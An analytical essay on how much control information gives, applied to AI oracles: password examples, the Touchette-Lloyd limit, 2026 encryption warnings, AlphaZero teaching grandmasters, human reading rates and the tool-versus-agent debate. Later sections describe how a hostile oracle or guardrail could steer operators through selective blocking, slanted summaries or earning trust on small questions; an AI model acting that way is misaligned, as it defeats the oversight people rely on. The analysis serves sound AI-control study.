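To measure control, he imagined giving a person a random goal and letting an onlooker see only the outcome. The person has as many bits of control as the onlooker can learn about the goal from the outcome. Someone who can set ten switches however they like has ten bits of control, because the onlooker can tell from the switches which of 1,024 goals the person was given.

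A simple example suggests that each bit a person learns can give them one more bit of control. Suppose a switch controls a lamp, but half the time somebody has secretly reversed the wiring. A person who doesn't know the wiring has no control, because the lamp has a 50% chance of being on whichever way they set the switch. If they learn one bit, whether the wiring is reversed, they can turn the lamp on or off at will, which is one bit of control. Wentworth conjectured that observing N more bits could never add more than N bits of control.

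He then concluded that this was false, and gave a counterexample. In it, a channel can carry a million-bit message but is protected by a random 50-bit password. If the sender enters the right password, the message goes through. Otherwise the output is all zeros. Someone who knows the password has a million bits of control, while someone who doesn't has one chance in 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, of guessing it, and so has about a billionth of a bit of control on average.

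The fifty bits of the password are far from equally valuable:

| Bits of the password known | Chance of guessing the rest | Control, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | a billionth of a bit |
| 25 | 1 in 34 million | 0.03 bits |
| 40 | 1 in 1,024 | about 1,000 bits |
| 49 | 1 in 2 | about 500,000 bits |
| 50 | certain | 1,000,000 bits |

Each bit doubles the chance of guessing correctly. The first adds almost nothing, while the last adds about half a million bits of control.

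### Touchette and Lloyd's limit

A theorem from physics seems to rule this out. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that each bit a controller gathers about a system can reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than the controller could manage without information. If X is the state of the system beforehand, X′ its state afterwards and C what the controller observed and acts on, then

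H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C),

where B is the largest reduction possible for a "blind" controller, one that acts without observing the system.

The simplest example is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that a controller can either flip or leave alone. A controller that can't see the bit achieves nothing, because a flipped random bit is still random. A controller that sees the bit can use that one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy, by flipping the bit whenever it is 1 so that it always ends up as 0.

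B isn't always zero. For example, pressing a button that closes every valve in a plant removes all uncertainty about their positions, even if the operator didn't know which were open.

The proof rests on the idea that a controller that has made its observation is blind from then on, though it starts with less uncertainty:

1. After observing C, the controller's remaining uncertainty about the system is H(X|C) on average. It can now remove at most B bits, so H(X|C) − H(X′|C) ≤ B.
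2. The observation itself removed I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C) bits. Adding this to both sides gives H(X) − H(X′|C) ≤ B + I(X;C).
3. Someone who did not see the observation is at least as uncertain about the final state, so H(X′) is at least H(X′|C). The limit follows.

Touchette and Lloyd also applied the theorem to chaotic systems, where small uncertainties grow. This gives a minimum rate at which an operator needs answers. Suppose the range of positions a system might be in doubles every hour, and the operator can't shrink it without information about the system. The operator then needs at least one bit an hour to keep the range from growing. If an oracle answers one yes-or-no question every two hours, then after ten hours the range has doubled ten times and the answers have halved it at most five times, so it is at least 32 times as wide as at the start.

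### Why the password does not break the limit

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem measures how predictable the outcome becomes, while Wentworth's password example measures how many outcomes a person can choose between. Without the password, the channel's output is almost certain to be all zeros. Knowing the password doesn't make the output more predictable, but it lets the sender choose any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ messages.

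A variation on the example looks more like a real conflict. Suppose the password protects a million switches in random positions, and a wrong guess leaves them unchanged. Someone who knows the password can turn them all off, so fifty bits of information remove a million bits of entropy. Guessing blindly would remove almost none.

The theorem still holds because of how it defines B. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd compare the informed controller with the best that a blind one could do from any starting conditions, not just the actual ones, including the case where the password is always the same. A blind controller that happened to enter that password every time would turn off all the switches, so B is about a million. The theorem therefore allows a reduction of up to a million and fifty bits. It does not imply that an oracle that sends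 only fifty bits can give its operator only a little more power than they had before.

Entropy is also a poor measure of success, because an operator can be quite certain about the state of a plant that has burned down. Touchette and Lloyd note that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a wider range of costs. In the choice between two policies, half a bit was worth 30 or 0.3, depending on the costs.

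### What the holder can do next

One reply to the password example is that a password is only as useful as what its holder can do with it. Someone who knows the code to a safe but can't enter the building gains nothing from it. The person sending the million-bit message also needs a million bits' worth of things to say. If the aim is to contain an AI by limiting what it learns, the same point suggests limiting what it can do with what it learns, so that it can make little use of a password it discovers.

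To control a system with a one-bit answer, a person also has to know how the system works. dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, accepts that there is no upper limit on the control one bit can unlock, and asks what else a person must know to use it. The post models the world as a long row of bits that change according to fixed rules. Locating one bit in a row of a billion takes 30 bits. By the post's formulas, listing one by one a million changes that a password triggers would take about 120 million bits, but a rule such as "if the password is right, swap these two blocks" describes them all in about 140 bits.

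Someone with a stolen bank password relies on regularities like this. The password gives them so much control because the bank has already built a website where anyone with the password can move the money, so they don't need to understand the bank's software.

An operator can do the same for an oracle's answer by preparing for it, as the engineers did by having their pump software ready to install.

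### The encryption warnings of December 2026

A public example is the joint statement that the NSA, the US agency responsible for making and breaking codes, issued with two other agencies on 2 December 2026. While testing unreleased AI models, researchers at Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the companies had told the US government. The three agencies confirmed that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use" but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not identify the affected methods.

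The public learned little more than an operator would from an oracle that answered "yes" when asked whether a weakness exists, but institutions still acted on that information. The NSA told the owners of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance also told operators to find and remove several methods the government had not approved. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the faster move the same day. A cryptography researcher told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

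The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian standards, followed on 3 December. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that it promised a faster timetable for retiring older methods. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems in several years' time, but now aim for the first half of 2027. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a report that four bitcoin wallets, inactive since the network's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins to more secure addresses within hours of the warning. The timing suggests that the owners were responding to it, though they may have had other reasons.

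Such a short message could have this effect because people had already prepared the response. Replacement standards existed, and President Trump had signed an order in June to speed up the move to them. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses don't affect those standards. An organisation should therefore move to them even if it doesn't know which of its older methods is weak. Knowing the weak method would matter to an organisation that can replace only one system at a time and has to decide which to replace first.

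Here is an invented example of how the warning could change a decision. Suppose a hospital group plans to replace its encryption over five years. It thinks there is a 2% chance that someone will break the old encryption before then, which would cost $100 million. Replacing it now would remove that risk but cost an extra $10 million. The expected loss from waiting is $2 million, so the group waits. If the warning raises its estimate to 20%, the expected loss becomes $20 million, and the group should pay the extra $10 million.

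Waiting may be riskier than it looks. In the release that Tsai quotes, the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If someone copies the hospitals' records in 2026, new encryption in 2029 won't protect those copies.

### Who else hears the answer

Attackers also learned from the warning that a search for weaknesses could succeed, much as Kasparov would have learned from a signal of "now!" that a winning move existed. They would still have to find the weakness, and the two companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. The dates might have helped others judge how hard the work was.

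The government was apparently worried about this as well. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the labs had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. According to VandeHei, the administration asked the labs to pause this research, and the NSA then issued its public warning sooner than the companies expected. The NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

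Almost no outsiders could check the warning, so its effect depended on trust. Soghoian writes that much of the cryptography community sees the NSA as malicious and that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery, but they may have relied on the same disclosures. The companies' decision to speed up their own migrations is perhaps better evidence, because doing so will take money and effort.

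A false or exaggerated warning would also do harm. If its risk were still 2%, the hospital group would be spending $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $2 million. Soghoian worries that a rushed migration will be far more expensive than a planned one and could take important systems down. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings and should treat the migration as a long-term priority, not an emergency. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but advised businesses to adopt the new methods quickly.

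Part of the confusion came from using one answer to settle two questions. Whether there is a weakness is a yes-or-no question, but an organisation also has to decide how fast to move. The agencies told operators of classified systems to accelerate their migration immediately and told everyone that there was no immediate threat. Both statements can be right, because a large migration takes years and has to start long before the danger arrives, but a hurried reader could take either one as the whole message.

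In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) concludes that the best measure of readiness is now how easily an organisation can change its encryption, rather than its confidence in any single method. If the hospital group could make the change for $3 million instead of $10 million, it should act on any warning that raised its estimate of the risk above 3%, and a false alarm would waste $1 million instead of $8 million.

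## What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, and how fast people can learn

The public warning about encryption was short because the agencies withheld the details. Even if the agencies had published everything, most readers would have learned only what they had the time and background to follow. The same limit applies to people who question an oracle, even when its answers can be any length. Chess again provides some evidence, this time from players who studied ideas from a machine at length instead of receiving its moves during a game.

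### Finding chess ideas that people did not have

Google DeepMind trained the program AlphaZero by having it play against itself, with no human games to copy, and it became far stronger at chess than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, asked whether AlphaZero had learned anything about chess that people did not know, and whether people could learn it too. AlphaZero can't explain its moves in words, so they had to look for its ideas in its internal calculations.

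Each layer of AlphaZero's neural network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to another list of numbers, *v*, and that the product *v* · *z* measures how strongly the concept is present in the position. To find such lists, they used the way AlphaZero plans. It explores many possible continuations, chooses one and rejects the others. The researchers looked for a *v* with few non-zero entries such that

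v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

after every move *t*, where z⁺ comes from the chosen continuation and z⁻ from a rejected one. A *v* that satisfies this stands for something the chosen plan always has at least as much of, such as active pieces. Reversing the inequality finds things that AlphaZero avoids. The method misses any concept that the network stores in a more complicated form.

To focus on advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. Most of the candidate ideas they found were still useless, and they filtered these out with two tests.

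To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. It had to be able to play chess but not yet apply the concept, so they picked a version that chose the same move as the final one in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

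The novelty test compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. For each concept, the researchers tried to reconstruct *v* from patterns that the network detects in human games, and then from patterns in AlphaZero's own games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of a thousand candidates, about 17 would pass both tests. A concept could pass the novelty test even if people already understood it but seldom had a chance to use it, so passing shows only that the concept is rare in human games.

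One of the surviving concepts appears in a position where a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5, where a pawn could attack it, and then retreated to e3. This takes an extra move, but it provokes Black into advancing a pawn that would have protected the king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but combining them this way surprised the grandmaster.

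Other chess programs also seem to depart from human ideas as they calculate. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. If this is typical, the most valuable part of what a machine has learned may be the hardest to explain in familiar terms.

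### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts, so the players had to work out from the examples what the puzzles had in common.

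A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives this average a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Any set of whole-number changes that matches these counts and this average has a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, but less clearly so.

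The larger uncertainty is what the players learned. After seeing AlphaZero's answers to a dozen puzzles, a player may realise that the solution is usually a quiet, odd-looking move and start looking for such moves without understanding any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think grandmasters are less susceptible because they look for unusual ideas anyway. When they taught the student network, they guarded against a similar problem by comparing it with a network trained on random positions. To do the same with people, they would have needed another group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero moves.

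The new puzzles may also have been slightly easier than the old ones, since the researchers divided them at random and each player saw only a few. The study measured agreement with AlphaZero, not results in games or what players remembered a month later. The study is reasonable evidence that some of the world's best players can learn something from a superhuman program by studying a few examples. It is much weaker evidence that they learned the thirteen concepts, and it doesn't show whether ordinary players could.

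The solutions contained very little information. The line that begins with the bishop move to g5 is eleven moves long, counting both sides, so at about 5 bits a move it takes about 55 bits to write down. If twelve puzzles each came with one such line, the whole lesson would be about 660 bits, which is less than a paragraph of text. The researchers still limited the number of puzzles because each one required long analysis. The players could read the moves almost at once but needed much longer to work out why the moves were good.

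A familiar word can convey an idea much faster. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares a word to an entry number in a codebook that the speaker and listener share. A chess player who hears "fork" understands that one piece is attacking two others, because the player has already learned what a fork is. People have no words for AlphaZero's concepts, and they learn new words slowly. The paper cites an estimate that a 20-year-old native speaker of American English knows about 42,000 words, which is about six new words a day since birth.

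### How many bits a second a person can handle

In 2019, Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared how fast speakers of 17 languages convey information. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits, depending on the language. Speakers of languages with more information per syllable tend to speak more slowly, so all 17 languages convey about 39 bits a second.

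A listener who has followed the conversation learns less than that, because they can often guess the next word. "Protein" is a rare word, but it is easy to predict at the end of a sentence about why people should eat fish. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was from the previous half-minute or so of conversation. In nearly 55,000 stretches of English conversation, a word carried about 4 bits on average, and people conveyed 13 bits a second.

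*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) argues that people do nearly everything at about 10 bits a second. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. The rate is similar in tasks that require little movement. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A champion studied a cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, a rate of 65/5.5 = 11.8 bits a second.

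| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes (world record) | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Conversation in English, allowing for context | 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards (2018 record) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 |

All the figures except the one for conversation come from Zheng and Meister's table. Reading is three or four times faster than their headline rate. That difference hardly matters when they compare the headline rate with the roughly one billion bits a second that reach the senses, but it matters more to an operator planning a day's reading.

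Whether 10 bits a second is a limit on the whole brain depends on what one counts. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate includes only differences that change the result of a task. If a typist presses a key harder, the text stays the same, so the extra force isn't counted. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking might have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025). This disagreement matters little for oracles, since studying an answer is a conscious task.

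An oracle might try to get around the limit by showing pictures instead of text. A picture can make an answer easier to understand, but people retain much less of it than they think. Zheng and Meister discuss an artist who draws whole cities from memory after a helicopter flight. Even if he had correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have acquired 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or about 4 bits a second. A brain implant might not help either. According to Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*, the study suggests that people would communicate through one at the same 10 bits a second, because thinking is the slow part.

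### A day's reading and a day's writing

Suppose an operator reads an oracle's answers for eight hours without a break, at 250 words a minute. That is slightly faster than the average of 238 for non-fiction that Xie and Alanwar cite. If each word carries 10 bits, the operator takes in

250 × 10 / 60 ≈ 42 bits a second,

or 1.2 million bits in the day. This is probably too high, because it makes little allowance for context. Less generous assumptions give:

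| Assumption | Bits per second | Bits in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 250 words a minute at 10 bits a word | 42 | 1,200,000 |
| 250 words a minute at 4 bits a word, as in conversation | 17 | 480,000 |
| Zheng and Meister's general rate | 10 | 288,000 |
| The record rate for memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 141,000 |

Even 1.2 million bits is only 150 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph from a phone. The operator gets through 120,000 words in a day, about the length of a long novel. They would remember only a fraction of it, and would understand still less if the subject was new.

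A language model can write far more than one person can read. At 50 words a second, roughly the pace of an ordinary commercial model, one copy writes 4.3 million words a day, enough to occupy 36 full-time readers. A company that ran a thousand copies would need 36,000 readers. Mathematicians have already faced this problem with the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which would take about ten years to read if it were written in ordinary prose.

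Much of that text would be repetition or rough work that nobody needs to see, so the word count exaggerates how much the reader misses. But if the operator wants to approve everything the copies do before it takes effect, nearly all the copies will spend nearly all their time waiting.

### Why fast systems leave their readers behind

Waiting is central to the essayist Gwern's case against oracles in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern uses "tool AI" to mean a system that only provides information, as an oracle does, and "agent AI" to mean one that acts on its own. Gwern argues that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools, so a world that relies on tools for safety is unstable.

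The argument from speed rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much one can gain by speeding up part of a process. If people account for a share *h* of the total time, faster machines cannot make the whole process more than 1/*h* times as fast. Suppose an oracle takes an hour to diagnose a fault in a plant, and an engineer then spends an hour reading the diagnosis. If a new oracle is ten times faster, the total falls from 120 minutes to 66, so the whole process is less than twice as fast. An equally fast system that acted on its own diagnosis would need six minutes.

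Gwern gives high-frequency trading as a case where no firm can wait for people to make decisions. Trading that fast also makes mistakes expensive, because losses can mount before anyone works out what has gone wrong. In "advanced chess", where people and engines play as teams, accuracy was a problem as well as speed. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to check for blunders. Later, the human partner mainly picked from the engine's suggestions, and from about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings beforehand.

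The essay also argues that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose which experiment to run next, or which data to study, learns faster than one that takes whatever it is given, just as a good player of twenty questions learns more by choosing each question carefully. An agent can also choose only to answer questions, so the best possible agent should be at least as good as the best possible tool.

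This last step compares the two only by how well they perform the task. It leaves out the damage an agent with the wrong goal could do, which is the reason for wanting an oracle. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Much of an agent's ability may come from a component that learned to predict a large, fixed collection of text, so the difference in intelligence could also be smaller than the essay suggests, though the difference in speed would remain.

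Companies have so far followed the incentives that Gwern describes. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems act more like agents because users want this and it makes business sense. An oracle might also recommend becoming an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks for the most effective plan within their resources, those resources include an exceptionally capable AI, so the best plan may well be to let it act.

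### Decisions that leave time to read

Amdahl's law also implies that reading adds little delay when the rest of the work is slow. If a company needs a year to test a new vaccine, spending a week on an oracle's explanation of why it should work adds about 2% to the total time. A competitor that skipped the reading would finish a week earlier but would be more likely to waste the year. The most important decisions for a government or a laboratory are often like this, because construction, clinical trials and legislation take far longer than reading. Zheng and Meister make a similar point about daily life in a passage quoted by Caltech. They say people need the full 10 bits a second "only in worst-case situations", because their surroundings usually change much more slowly.

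This reply is strongest for one large decision and weaker for a project made up of many small ones. Suppose the vaccine team also makes 200 routine choices a day, and each needs ten minutes of reading. That would take about 33 hours a day, or the full-time work of about four people. The team will be tempted to let a system make the routine choices and refer only the important ones to a person. Somebody then has to recognise the important ones, which is hard for the same reason that chess players find it hard to know when to ask for help.

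Military competition is harder still, because an opponent can force quick decisions. A government might spend a month considering a treaty, but it can't take that long to decide how to respond to a missile or a computer attack already under way. An operator can prepare for some of these cases by asking the oracle in advance what to do and writing down the answers.

### What summaries and checks can save

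People don't need to read most of an oracle's output. If the operator wants a factorisation or a formally stated proof, a program can check it, and the operator only has to understand the question. Gwern notes that Bostrom suggested people could also check a random sample of the answers when checking them all is impractical.

The operator will probably rely on summaries for everything else. A one-page summary of a 400-page report can leave out a serious drawback or present a plan in the most attractive way. The operator can ask for the strongest objections to the plan or have a separate system write the summary, though a copy of the oracle with the same faults or aims may omit the same things. Gwern expects people to check less as they trust a tool more, which would help a hostile oracle that had earned their trust on small questions.

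Teaching can save more time than summarising if the operator will face similar questions again. Xie and Alanwar describe an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly described the same abstract figures to each other. One pair began by describing a figure as someone ice skating with two arms stretched out in front, and ended up calling it "the ice skater". An operator and an oracle could develop similar shorthand, so that a few words stood for an idea that first took an afternoon to explain. The grandmasters had started to learn such ideas, though they had no names for them. But an operator and an oracle may attach different meanings to the same phrase. In another study that Xie and Alanwar cite, a group of 100 people had between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns like "penguin", and each person assumed that others shared their own.

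### When a program reads the answers

If a program reads the answers, human reading speed no longer limits how fast they can be used. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes uses for its Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without goals of its own. People could use it for ordinary scientific research or to help build more capable AI safely. They could also use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

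The paper's methods for keeping such a system from becoming an agent resemble the design of the counterfactual oracle. The developers would fix its training objective independently of its interactions with the real world, or limit it to questions about hypothetical situations. Yoshua Bengio, who led the work, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the approach. The 2026 proof by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues about disinterested predictors requires that the effects of a predictor's answers never influence its training. This is harder to ensure for a guardrail that runs all day. If the developers retrain it on records of what happened after it allowed some actions and blocked others, its own answers will have shaped the new data.

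Letting programs read the answers also weakens the distinction between an oracle and an agent. Gwern quotes Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of tool AI, who said that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then shows the result to a person, whereas an agent carries it out. If the operator connects the oracle to a program that carries out whatever it recommends, the combined system is an agent, even though the oracle still only answers questions.

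A guardrail is safer than that because it can block an action but can't propose one. It still has some influence. If an agent suggests 10,000 actions a day and the guardrail allows or blocks each one, its decisions carry up to 10,000 bits a day that nobody reads. A hostile guardrail could steer a project by blocking every route but one, much as an oracle could by proving some claims and refusing to prove others.

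An honest guardrail needs to be extraordinarily accurate. If the actions it allows have, on average, a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm, then 10,000 actions a day will cause about one serious harm every day. To reduce this to one a century, the average risk must be below about 3 in a billion. Nobody could confirm from experience that a predictor's estimates were right at that level, because only one case would be expected in the first century.

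Human inspection can't close the gap either. An operator who spends just over a minute on each action can review about 400 in an eight-hour day, or 4% of the total. If they choose the 400 at random and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.75% of the actions were harmful, which still allows for up to 75 a day. This assumes that the operator would recognise a harmful action in a minute, but they might miss one that takes months to do damage.

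The operator can't follow every action, so they have to understand the rules under which the program acts. They need to know what the guardrail counts as harm, how it adds up risks from many small actions, and what the agent will do when the guardrail blocks it. They must also be able to stop the system before losses grow, which traders have sometimes failed to do. A 10,000-word set of rules takes 40 minutes to read, and people could spend months debating it before turning the system on.
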